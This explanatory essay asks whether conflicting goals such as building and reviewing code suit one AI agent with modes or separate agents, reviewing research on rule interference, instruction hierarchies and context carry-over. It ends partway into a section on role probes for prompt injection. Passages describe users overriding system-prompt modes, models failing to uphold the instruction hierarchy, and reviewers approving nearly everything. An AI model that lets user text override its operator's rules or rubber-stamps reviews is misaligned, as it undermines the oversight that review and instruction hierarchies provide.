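# Separate agents or one agent with modes when objectives conflict

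## What two modes share and what two agents do not

Designers of AI systems often want one product to serve two conflicting objectives, such as speed and caution. They can build a single agent that switches between modes, or a separate agent for each objective. Institutions face the same choice with people. Under separation of duties, for example, the clerk who prepares a payment may not approve it. With AI, it is harder to distinguish one agent from two, because two agents can be copies of the same model, and one agent can change its instructions, tools and record of past work from one minute to the next.

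A software company might use one AI agent to write code, with instructions to finish features quickly in build mode and to find reasons to reject those features in review mode. The company could instead use two agents, a builder and a reviewer. Whether that would help depends on what the two roles would stop sharing and whether sharing it was doing any harm.

### Agents, modes and models

An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and a record of what it has done. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, has a shorter version: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). On each turn the program sends text to the model, the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the program carries it out. The program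 then adds the action and its result to the text for the next turn. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) writes this step as

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where *h* is the history, *a* the action, *o* the observation that came back, and ⊕ means "append". When the history outgrows the model's limit, the program cuts it.

The *context* is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In a coding agent, these cover the agent's identity, the limits on what it may do, safety rules and task conventions, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). In that paper's agent, a program assembles the system prompt at startup by checking which of many sections apply to the current situation and joining them together.

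A model's *weights* are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in its neural network, and training adjusts them repeatedly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treats the interface and other added components as part of the wider system. By that definition, switching the coding agent from build to review changes the system but not the model.

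A *mode* is a state of one agent, set by a switch, that determines which instructions apply. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes several. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The same session then switches to a mode in which the agent starts editing. The planning conversation stays in the context unless the user has enabled an option to clear it and then selects that option.

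A person operates that switch, but the model can also switch modes itself. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines an agent with a library of skills, each consisting of a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes a tool. The agent selects a skill by matching the descriptions against its context. If the coding agent worked this way, the builder's own history would help determine when a review happened.

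### Contradictions, trade-offs and differences

An *objective* is whatever an agent's instructions, training or payment direct it to achieve in a given role. Two objectives *conflict* when doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on the other.

The most extreme conflict is a contradiction, in which no action can satisfy both orders. For example, merging a feature means adding its code to the main program, so "merge every finished feature" and "merge nothing" contradict each other if both apply to the same finished feature at the same time. A mode switch can remove this kind of contradiction by applying only one order at a time.

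When two orders involve a trade-off, an agent can partly meet both. Time spent hunting for defects is not spent on the next feature, but the agent can divide its time to serve both. Building and reviewing are mostly a trade-off. Every rejection lowers the count of finished features, but the company wants working software from both roles.

Two tasks can interfere with each other even when their objectives do not conflict. Summarising news and solving algebra problems, for example, do not conflict, because a system could be perfect at both. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four language models a conversation with six turns of news summarisation and then asked a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. Average accuracy fell by between 7.55% for GPT-4 and 22.56% for Mistral-7B, compared with asking the question without the earlier conversation. These models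 are far behind current ones, so the sizes of the drops may no longer hold. Still, a loss from sharing does not prove that two objectives conflict, and an experiment on unrelated tasks cannot show how much extra harm, if any, a conflict would add.

### Four things that two roles can share

Two roles can share up to four things: instructions, conversation history, weights, and authority (the tools and permissions a role holds).

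Claude Code offers separate agents as well as modes. In Anthropic's documentation, a *subagent* works in its own context window with its own system prompt and list of tools, and returns its results to the main conversation. It runs on the same model as that conversation unless a developer names another. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a security reviewer, which is similar to the reviewer in the software company.

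| | One agent with modes | Two agents, same model | Two agents, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Partly shared: the mode's own rules change, the rest stays | Separate, except for files that both load | Separate, except for files that both load |
| Conversation history | Shared, unless the switch clears it | Separate, except for what one passes to the other | Separate, except for what one passes to the other |
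| Weights | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Authority | Shared, unless the switch changes it | Separate only if the designer makes it so | Separate only if the designer makes it so |

The exceptions in the table are common. A custom subagent in Claude Code loads the project's standing instruction file by default, so the reviewer would read much of the same guidance as the builder.

Authority is easy to overlook because it sits outside the model, in the program that carries out the actions. In Claude Code, a developer can withhold the file-editing tools from a reviewing subagent but can't always restrict its permission mode. If the main conversation runs in a mode that approves edits automatically, the subagent runs in that mode too, and Claude Code ignores any stricter setting in the subagent's definition. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes lasting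 conversation from lasting authority. An agent that begins its review with an empty history but still holds the password to the release server has lost its earlier conversation but not its authority. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) lists a real difference in tool authority among the few durable reasons to create a second agent. Without such a reason, it recommends starting with one supervised agent.

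When two agents run on the same weights, any difference in capability between them comes from the text in their contexts. *Context as a Resource* (2026) formalizes this by treating every context as a query to the same probability distribution. A builder and a reviewer on one model therefore share any blind spots that come from training. Zhu and Cai also point out that copies of one model with different role names do not automatically provide independent evidence.

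The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how separate two roles are. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which defines an agent as a base model, a system prompt and a set of tools, proves that one conversation can replace several agents if they share a base model and each sees the full history so far. The conversation swaps in the right system prompt at each step, so the model receives the same prompt and history as it would with separate agents. By induction over the steps, both arrangements produce the same distribution of transcripts. The proof assumes that tools behave predictably, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that the model's outputs are deterministic or draw on the same random numbers.

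So if the company sets up a separate reviewer on the same model and pastes in the builder's whole transcript, the two agents behave like one agent with modes. The only remaining difference would be in authority.

The paper's experiments fit the proof fairly well. They ran automatically designed multi-agent workflows as a single conversation on GPT-4o mini. For workflows from a method called AFlow, scores on six benchmarks changed by between +1.0 and −3.7 points. The largest drop was on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, where the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 and the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. In these runs, the program added each new role's instructions to the end of the conversation and left the earlier ones in view. This is looser than the setup in the proof, where the new instructions replace the old ones. All the roles were also cooperating on one task, so the results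 don't show what happens when one role's job is to reject another's work.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task with *W* independent branches of *L* steps each. If one agent works through them all in a single growing context, the extra error from context length grows with (*WL*)², so doubling the branches quadruples it. If each branch starts with a fresh context, doubling the branches only doubles the extra error, although handing over each branch's results adds a penalty. A single agent that clears its context between branches gets the same benefit as a team, and the paper calls the second agent "incidental". The model is stylised and assumes independent branches. A review depends on the code under review, so the handover would have to include more information.

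### Measuring interference

*Interference* is the score on a task when an agent handles it alone, minus the score when the task shares something with another task:

interference = score alone − score shared

Each task has its own interference, which is positive when performance drops and negative when it improves. Psychologists have long used the same comparison on people. In *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking*, participants scored 63.1% on a memory task alone and 49.6% when they were also driving, an interference of 13.5 points.

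Here is how it might look for the software company, with invented numbers. The builder's score is how many of 100 features pass a set of hidden tests. The reviewer's score is how many correct verdicts it gives on 100 changes, half of which contain a planted defect. (Counting only the defects it catches would give a perfect score to a reviewer that rejected everything.)

| | Alone | Shared, case A | Interference, case A | Shared, case B | Interference, case B |
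|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 80 | 74 | 6 | 85 | −5 |
| Reviewing | 75 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 18 |

In case A, the agent gets worse at both building and reviewing. Perhaps the reviewing rules make it hesitate while it builds, and the rush to finish makes it careless while it reviews. In case B, it gets better at building but worse at reviewing. The list of defects from earlier reviews might help it write better code, but its own arguments for that code are still in its context and might lead it to approve nearly everything. It scores 57 as a reviewer, and approving every change would score 50.

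Averaging the two scores would hide the difference. The average is 77.5 alone, 70 in case A and 71 in case B, which makes case B look slightly better, but a company that relies on the review to keep defects out would much prefer case A.

For this reason, researchers who study walking while thinking distinguish the two effects. They calculate each task's percentage change from its single-task score, using a formula given in *Cognitive‐motor interference during goal‐directed upper‐limb movements*, in which a negative number means a loss. Plotting one change against the other shows the pattern. *Feasibility of Dual-Task Gait Training for Community-Dwelling Adults after Stroke* uses the term "mutual interference" for losses on both tasks, as in case A, and "cognitive-priority trade-off" for slower walking with improved thinking, as in case B.

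A change in performance should count as no change if it falls within a margin around zero. *Measuring treatment effects on dual-task performance* proposes setting that margin at the smallest change that matters to a patient, but says nobody yet knows that value. Tests of language models have the same difficulty. In the algebra test by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-3.5's performance fell by 10.37% after the summaries, but the spread was ±11.34, so the result is too uncertain to count as a loss.

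### Two baselines at equal cost

The claim that sharing "degrades both" tasks compares two shared scores with two solo scores. The comparison is fair only if the solo agents had no more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each task than the shared agent did. Suppose that in case A the builder and the reviewer each had 100,000 tokens when they worked alone, while the shared agent had 100,000 for both tasks and used half on each. The company repeats the solo runs with 50,000 tokens each, and the scores are 75 for building and 68 for reviewing. Interference falls from 6 to 1 for building and from 9 to 2 for reviewing, so most of the apparent damage came from the shared agent having fewer tokens for each task.

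This problem affects published comparisons. Zhu and Cai cite work from 2026 in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent designs on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

Comparing one agent with several at equal token counts is also a different test from comparing them at equal cost. A model can store its processing of text it has already read, and one continuing conversation can reuse that store. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* points out that separate agents that do not share the store have to process the common background again. On the same budget, they may have less money left for new work. A task could therefore show interference at equal token counts but none at equal cost, so a fair report of the result would state which one the experimenters held fixed.

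The baseline's conversation history also matters. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a model that has just done a different task with one that has just done the same task. This removes the effect of merely having a longer context, but it also sets a higher baseline, because earlier examples of the same task usually help. Figures from Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change a result. Mistral-7B did 12% better at algebra after six turns of judging film reviews than it did with no prior turns, and 33% better after six turns of algebra. The film reviews therefore improved performance relative to the baseline with no prior turns, but reduced it by about 16% relative to the same-task baseline (1.12 / 1.33 ≈ 0.84). Both figures have wide spreads, but the change of sign comes from the baseline alone.

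For the software company, the useful comparison is between review mode and the agent it would otherwise run, which is a reviewer with a fresh context, its own instructions and the same budget. The same-task baseline is better for finding out why a loss occurred.

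## Contradictory rules in one system prompt

The software company can put the rules for build mode and review mode in one system prompt, with a line stating the agent's current mode. Some of the rules will contradict each other, such as "merge every finished feature" and "merge nothing". Research on prompts with many rules shows that contradictions make performance substantially worse, but nearly all of it concerns rules that apply at the same time. A mode switch is meant to apply only one mode's rules at a time.

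### Twenty rules at once

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured how well models obey rules as the number of rules in a prompt grows. They wrote 24 short rules about the form or content of an answer, such as "at most 50 words", "all lowercase" or "valid JSON", and used the 22 that a program could check. From these, they drew random sets of 1 to 20 rules, 30 sets at each size, and tested each set on ten requests for advice. They kept sets with contradictory rules because real prompts also contain contradictions.

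They then repeated the test on school maths problems and programming tasks. The table gives the average share of rules that each model followed.

| Model | Advice, 1 rule | Advice, 5 rules | Advice, 20 rules | Maths, 20 rules | Code, 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 59.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 43.3% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 44.3% |

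If the rules didn't affect each other, the shares would stay near their one-rule level however many rules the prompt held. For Sonnet on advice, the interference at twenty rules is therefore 36 points. The ranking of the models depends on the task, since GPT-5-mini is far behind on advice and maths but almost level with Sonnet on code. The paper's term for the repeated tests is "multi-task degradation", but each prompt contained only one task, so the figures don't show what happens when an agent has two jobs.

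In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight rules, including one that required valid JSON. Its 29-word JSON reply satisfied four of the rules, but choosing JSON led it to break the other four, which required a closing "Summary:" line, a short title, a section headed "Assumptions" and no capital letters.

### Pairs that clash and pairs that cannot coexist

To find out which rules get in each other's way, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs. For each pair they calculated an interaction score:

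interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which the model follows each rule when given that rule alone, and P(A and B) is the rate at which it follows both when they appear together. If the rules were independent, the model would follow both at a rate of P(A) × P(B). A negative score means the rules clash, and a positive score means they help each other.

One pair of rules required Sonnet to wrap the whole response in a code fence (markers that make text display as computer code) and to include a section headed "Alternatives". When each rule was given alone, Sonnet followed the code-fence rule at a rate of 1.00 and the Alternatives rule at 0.75. If the rules were independent, Sonnet would follow both at a rate of 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.75. The observed rate was 0.05, so the interaction score is 0.05 − 0.75 = −0.70. The lowest possible score for this pair is −0.75, because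 the joint rate can't fall below zero.

A reply can satisfy both of these rules by putting the heading inside the fence, and one in twenty replies did. For 15 other pairs, no reply can satisfy both rules. Nine of them require JSON along with something the format doesn't allow, such as a markdown heading. Another requires at most 50 words and at least 150. Low scores on these 15 pairs result from the prompt, and a better model would score no higher.

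That leaves 216 pairs of rules that a model could obey. Sonnet did significantly worse than expected on 26 of them, or 12%. The exact rate is doubtful because the paper's 95% interval for it, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include 12%. Rules also helped each other about as often as they clashed. Sonnet showed a significant positive interaction on 42 pairs, many of which involved the rule to name at least two sources.

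The impossible pairs explain only part of the collapse. If all 22 rules applied at once, a reply could give up JSON, the code fence, the lowercase rule and one of the two word limits, and no impossible pair would remain among the other 18 rules (82%). A reply in JSON could follow at most 12 (55%). The true ceilings could be lower, since larger combinations of rules may also conflict, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below both. It also had the fewest clashing pairs of the three models, and Anand and Chattaraj attribute its collapse to the accumulation of rules.

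In another test, Sonnet kept all the rules in one prompt but rewrote each list once, grouping similar rules and adding a note about which should take priority when two conflicted. Across sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's share by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, and made no clear difference to Sonnet's own. A priority note doesn't let a model follow two incompatible rules at once, but it can specify which one to drop, as a mode switch does for a whole set of rules.

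### Conflict, load and harm to the task

A model might break more rules in a long list because the rules conflict or because there are so many. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tried to measure the part that comes from conflict. They call a pair of contradictory rules a hard conflict, and a pair that is difficult but possible to obey a soft conflict. They built sets of two to ten rules and screened out the hard conflicts. Llama-3.3-70B still followed fewer of the rules as the sets grew, from 88% in sets of two to 66% in sets of ten.

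To score the soft conflicts, they gave the model each pair of rules several times and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two. A rule set's conflict score is the sum of these counts over all its pairs, divided by the number of rules. Compliance, measured after the model had tried to repair its response, tended to be lower for sets with higher scores. The correlation was −0.79 for sets of two rules and −0.37 for sets of ten.

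The −0.79 is limited evidence because, for a set of two rules, the conflict score comes from testing the same pair on the same question, so it mostly predicts failure from earlier failure. The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict. For the code fence and Alternatives section rules, 95% of Sonnet's responses broke at least one rule, but 25% would have done so even if the rules had been independent. Unlike the interaction score, the conflict score doesn't subtract that 25%.

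The average conflict score rises from 0.24 for sets of two rules to 2.03 for sets of ten because each rule in a set of ten has nine partners instead of one. The average score divided by the number of partners is between 0.22 and 0.24 at every size, so each pair conflicts about as much in a long list as in a short one.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how many rules a model can follow when the rules don't conflict. GPT-4o mini was given a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. These replacements don't affect each other, and a program can check every word. Rules about the length, format and wording of one answer, by contrast, always affect each other, because each narrows the choice of answers that satisfy the rest. Over 642,430 replacements, the model's capacity was about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, and about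 half that when every word in the text needed replacing.

An older test that Kutomanov reviews shows how different the results can be when rules apply to the same text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Six rules are far fewer than 37, so the number of rules alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The comparison is loose, though, because the models differ and swapping words is easier than writing code.

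Rules can also make a model worse at its task, even when it would have satisfied them anyway. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and extracted five properties of its own solution, such as its length and method. They then asked the model to solve each problem again with those properties as requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 21 models but solved only 91.4% of the problems the second time. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% overall and 50.8% of the programming problems.

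Some of that loss would have happened without the requirements, because a model that solves a problem once may fail on another attempt. Qi and colleagues tested this with six models by lengthening maths problems without adding requirements. The models solved 93% to 98% of the problems, compared with 87% to 91% when the requirements were present. The requirements therefore lowered the solve rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

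*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that working on a task made models less likely to follow formatting rules, and that formatting rules lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 6 to 10 points. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93% on single maths problems without a formatting rule and 27% on chains of three problems with a formatting rule. The chaining may explain much of that fall.

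Some evidence also comes from coding agents. *Arbiter* (2026), which looks for contradictions inside agents' system prompts, cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues of the instruction files that developers keep with their code. In that study, files written by a language model made agents less successful and more expensive to run.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose the system prompt puts the agent in review mode and a user then writes "just merge it". Developers usually want the system prompt to take precedence, which is called an *instruction hierarchy*. If the model doesn't follow this hierarchy, a user can override the mode without using the mode switch.

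*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system prompt in 84.6% of such conflicts on average. Overall scores, which also cover conflicting text from tools, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Of the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came in.

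A model can detect a conflict between system and user instructions and still fail to prioritize the system prompt. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first word of Llama-3.1-8B's reply. In 26% of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, which suggests that the model detected the conflict. The system instruction seldom won. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that the same model's internal state reveals which instruction will win. Changing that state raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%, although the experiment covered only four kinds of conflict.

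The position of an instruction matters as well as its source. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different spellings for the same field name. The wording stayed the same while the placement changed. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that range fell to 23% to 63%. Models mentioned the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies.

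If a company puts both modes in one system prompt and the agent overlooks the switch between them, the order of the paragraphs may determine which rules the agent follows, and it probably won't report a problem.

### How a model follows "if X then A, else B"

In the experiments with stacked rules, every rule applied to every response. An agent with modes has to work out which mode it is in, follow that mode's rules and ignore the others. The interaction score of "merge every finished feature" and "merge nothing" doesn't measure whether it can do that.

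Thavarasa and Sukumar studied a very small version of this problem in *Test, then Route* (2026). Their prompt stated a rule (if the number is greater than 5, output "dog", otherwise output "cat"), gave eight worked examples and ended with a new number. They tested three open models in six languages, and accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 100% across the 18 combinations.

They then used *activation patching* to study how the models did it. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies its internal state at one layer from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Some prompts swapped the two outputs, so that a number greater than 5 called for "cat". This let them tell whether a layer carried the truth of the condition ("the number is greater than 5") or the answer word.

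In a band of middle layers, the copied state carried whether the condition was true. Copying the state from a prompt with a small number changed the answer almost every time. Copying it from a prompt with a large number and swapped outputs almost never changed the answer, even though that prompt had a different correct answer. In later layers, the copied state carried the answer word. The middle band met the paper's criterion for a separate step in 17 of the 18 combinations.

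The paper found no such general mechanism for choosing the output. One direction in the model's internal state switched "dog" to "cat", but it did almost nothing for "fox" and "owl".

So these models first evaluate the condition and then produce the matching answer. If larger agents handle modes the same way, they could fail at either step, by misjudging which mode they are in or by judging correctly and still acting on the wrong rules.

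The experiment was much simpler than a working agent, however. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the condition was a simple comparison, and each branch was a fixed answer, usually one word. In an agent with a review mode, each branch would be a page of rules governing many actions. Even 92.6% accuracy would be poor if the agent had to check its mode before every action, since it would go wrong about once in 14 checks. The mode line may also be far back in a conversation full of work from the other mode, which adds the problem of carry-over from earlier turns.

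One experiment by Laddha and colleagues comes closer to contradictory modes, because the model saw all the conflicting orders but only one applied. Each order had a priority number, and the model was told that the lowest number wins. Among replies that chose one of the orders, Qwen3.5-122B followed the priority rule in 95.4% when it reasoned before answering and in 75.7% when it didn't. The smallest Qwen models followed it in little more than 50%. When the count included replies that followed neither order, no model reliably reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. A stated priority rule therefore helps larger models a great deal, but in these tests it did not fully stop the losing order from interfering.

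### Rules that are present but inactive

An inactive rule is still text in the context, and irrelevant text can make a model's answers worse. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a possible mechanism involving "intrusion heads", parts of a model whose attention to an irrelevant sentence coincides with weaker support for the right answer. The irrelevant sentences came from unrelated subjects and were not instructions, so inactive rules may affect a model differently.

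Skills, which an agent loads when it needs them, offer a closer comparison. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents a collection that contained no skill tailored to the task. Claude still scored 3.0 points higher than with no skills. Kimi's score fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen's from 20.5% to 19.7%, apparently because they spent effort on instructions that didn't help. These drops are small, but they suggest stronger models are better at ignoring instructions that don't apply.

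The problem is worse when the rules are similar. In *SkillCoach* (2026), each agent had to pick the right skills from a library with 50 distractors. Unrelated distractors did the least harm, and those closely related to the right skill did the most. Build and review rules for the same software would be closely related too, since they mention the same files, tests and tools.

The company could avoid the problem by leaving the inactive rules out of the prompt until the agent needs them. But if the agent decides when to load them, it may not load them at all. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents loaded no skills 9.2% of the time when the library had no irrelevant skills, 13.0% with ten irrelevant skills added and 50.8% with 1,000. Two modes are far fewer than 1,000 skills, but even a 9.2% rate would mean that a reviewer sometimes worked without its review rules. A program that loads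 the rules whenever someone changes the mode would prevent this.

### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to compare a prompt that contains both modes' rules with one that contains only the active mode's rules. No published experiment appears to do this with contradictory modes while keeping everything else the same.

*Memento No More* (2025) comes nearest to testing contradictory rules in one prompt, although its hints for different tasks need not contradict each other. When Llama-3.1-70B received hints for the current task only, it succeeded on 96.9% of tasks in ToolQA, a test of tool use, and 89.1% in OfficeBench, a test of office work. When one prompt held the hints for all the tasks in a benchmark, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 92.8% in ToolQA and 89.9% in OfficeBench. The comparison involves two different models, and the authors tuned the combined hints for each model.

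In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Multi-Path Collaborative Reactive and Reflection agents* (2025), a single ChatGPT-3.5 conversation that switched between roles reasoned worse than separate conversations. But separate conversations have separate histories as well as separate instructions, so either difference could be the cause. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) studies the more general problem of one section of an agent's prompt affecting the behaviour that another section is meant to control, and notes that the evaluations of agent failures it reviews do not measure this.

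For the software company, the experiment would need four versions of the reviewer's prompt:

| Prompt | Contents | Invented review score |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | The review rules | 75 |
| Padded | The review rules and neutral text as long as the build rules | 74 |
| Compatible modes | The review rules, the rules of an inactive mode that does not contradict them, and a mode line | 72 |
| Contradictory modes | The review rules, the inactive build rules, and a mode line | 66 |

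With these invented scores, the contradictory prompt lowers the score by 9 points. The extra length accounts for 1 point, the presence of any inactive mode for 2, and the contradiction for 6. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would show the drop but not its causes.

Every run would start a new conversation with the same model, tools and budget. The two inactive rule sets would have to be equally long and about equally similar in wording to the review rules, given the results in *SkillCoach*. Half the runs would put the active rules first and half would put them last, because order had a large effect in Laddha and colleagues' results. The company would then repeat the test with build mode active, since the inactive rules might impair the builder less than the reviewer.

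Besides the review score, the experimenters would measure *leakage*, which is behaviour from one mode appearing in another. Here it would be the share of reviews in which the agent followed a build rule. This measure also needs the review-only prompt as a baseline, because a model may act like a builder even without build rules. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen models to choose a wrong answer to reading questions. On questions each model could answer, the smallest still chose the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 4% for the 27-billion-parameter model. A reviewer that approves too much might likewise be following its training rather than the build rules.

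The test would have to be fairly large. If the agent obeys its review rules 96% of the time with the review-only prompt and 94% of the time with both modes, you would need about 1,900 independent trials of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A 2-point drop could matter for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

A large loss from the contradictory prompt would be a reason to remove the inactive rules but not, by itself, a reason to create a second agent. A program could swap the rules each time a single agent changes modes, although the agent would still have the conversation from builder mode.

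## Switching modes within one conversation

When a program replaces the build rules with the review rules, the conversation from build mode usually stays in the context. The agent's next output then depends partly on what it wrote as a builder, even if it follows conditional rules well in a fresh prompt.

### Three modes in one context

Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, describe a system whose modes mixed in this way. In February 2026, Cheng built a personal reasoning aid, System A, from two files of instructions on a commercial chatbot platform. One file held a psychological portrait of Cheng, including values, self-image and patterns of attachment. The other defined three modes:

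- Analytical mode did ordinary reasoning and was not supposed to use the portrait.
- Emotional mode loaded the portrait automatically and could draw deep inferences from it.
- Meta mode analysed the system itself and, again, was not supposed to use the portrait.

The rules required confirmation at each switch and listed forbidden behaviour. But everything was in one context, and Cheng kept old conversations and often told the model to retrieve them.

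According to Cheng and Song, emotional mode brought the portrait into the context, and it stayed there after the switch to meta mode. An analysis of the system's design then became an analysis of the design as applied to Cheng's psychology. The results became part of the history, so later sessions began with even more of this material.

Within 48 hours of finishing System A, Cheng was handing decisions over to it. Cheng asked an acquaintance for criticism that didn't come from an AI, then replied with text from System A without disclosing its source. After a break and medicated sleep, Cheng built System B, in which changing modes meant deleting the conversation and opening a new one. Cheng and Song report no similar trouble with System B, although its analytical mode could no longer draw on anything from emotional mode.

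They conclude that only separate contexts could have kept the modes apart, and argue for this from the way language models use *attention*. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token *j* a weight:

weight of *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *q* represents the information needed at the current position, *k* represents the information available at each token, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. An exponential is never zero, so every token of the portrait gets some weight. An instruction to ignore the portrait can lower that weight but can't remove it, whereas leaving the portrait out of the context can.

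The argument shows that instructions can't guarantee isolation, but not that the remaining weight is large enough to change an answer, since the same formula gives some weight to every comma. Cheng and Song accept that models follow such instructions much more often than chance. They also predict, but didn't test, that longer isolation rules would weaken isolation by describing the forbidden material in more detail.

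This is a single case, and Cheng was the designer, the only user and one of the two people who analysed it. Cheng has a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, and a hypomanic episode can't be ruled out as an explanation for some of the behaviour. Besides separating the conversations in System B, Cheng had removed material that invited speculation about the user, and had just learned what could go wrong. The case shows a plausible way for modes to mix, but not how often they do or how much of the improvement came from separation.

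### One call or two

*Decoupling Logic from Persona* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two versions of an agent that gives advice in the voice of an anime character, either Goku or Makima. In the single-call version, the model works out the advice and phrases it in character in one response. In the separated version, a first call works out the advice from the current request and a few facts about the user. A second call receives a short record of what to say, along with the full conversation, and writes the reply in character.

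They tested two small models, compressed to run on a laptop, on two tasks. In one, a tired user plans to drink three energy drinks before pitching investors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and mostly counts required actions, such as recommending a nap. A response with no readable structured answer scores 0.15.

| Material added to the prompt | Llama 8B, single call | Llama 8B, separate call | Llama 8B, separate call with the material | Gemma 4B, single call | Gemma 4B, separate call | Gemma 4B, separate call with the material |
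|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Misleading conversation | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus a long user message | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus examples of the persona | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

In the single-call version, the persona changed the quality of the logic even with nothing added. Llama scored 0.72 as Goku and 0.62 as Makima, while Gemma scored 0.45 and 0.53. Each figure averages only ten runs, so the order of the characters may not mean much. With separate calls, the advice was identical for both characters because the first call's input mentioned neither. As Nakatsu and Wang point out, the constant scores in the "separate call" columns also result from the design, since the same input with the same random seed gives the same output.

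In the columns where the separate call did receive the added material, Llama still did much better than in the single-call version, but Gemma's score collapsed. Once there was a misleading conversation, splitting the work helped the smaller model only if the split also kept the conversation out. Keeping it out can also lower performance, as with Llama's 0.80, because the misleading conversation contained some correct advice that the isolated call never received.

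Much of the single-call collapse came from formatting failures. With all the material added, Llama left out the structured answer in 95% of runs. When Nakatsu and Wang scored the whole text regardless of format, Llama's score still fell from 0.78 to 0.38.

The persona call, which received the whole conversation, also got worse. Adding a long user message to the misleading conversation cut the share of required actions in the final reply from 0.78 to 0.38 on Llama and from 0.60 to 0.35 on Gemma, even though the prompt listed those actions. The user sees only this reply, so separation protected the reasoning better than it protected the advice. Separation also raised the time for a first reply on Llama from 18.2 to 28.2 seconds. In an earlier test with short, clean prompts, it didn't improve the logic (0.583 against 0.588).

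Larger models may be better at keeping a persona from affecting their reasoning. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave models 15 personas from different social classes and asked them 28 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% under every persona, although their stated preferences about money and careers changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy varied with the persona's class, and the difference persisted in a larger run. A perfect score can hide a small effect, though, and the models were not also put through a long misleading conversation.

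### How models tell roles apart

A designer might try to keep modes apart by labelling the text that belongs to each. Chat models already label text by *role*, using special markers to separate system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built *role probes* to test whether a model's internal state follows these markers. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for all five roles in turn, then trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal state at each token. Because each passage was the same under every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to a real conversation, a probe gives the probability that the model represents a token as, say, its own reasoning.

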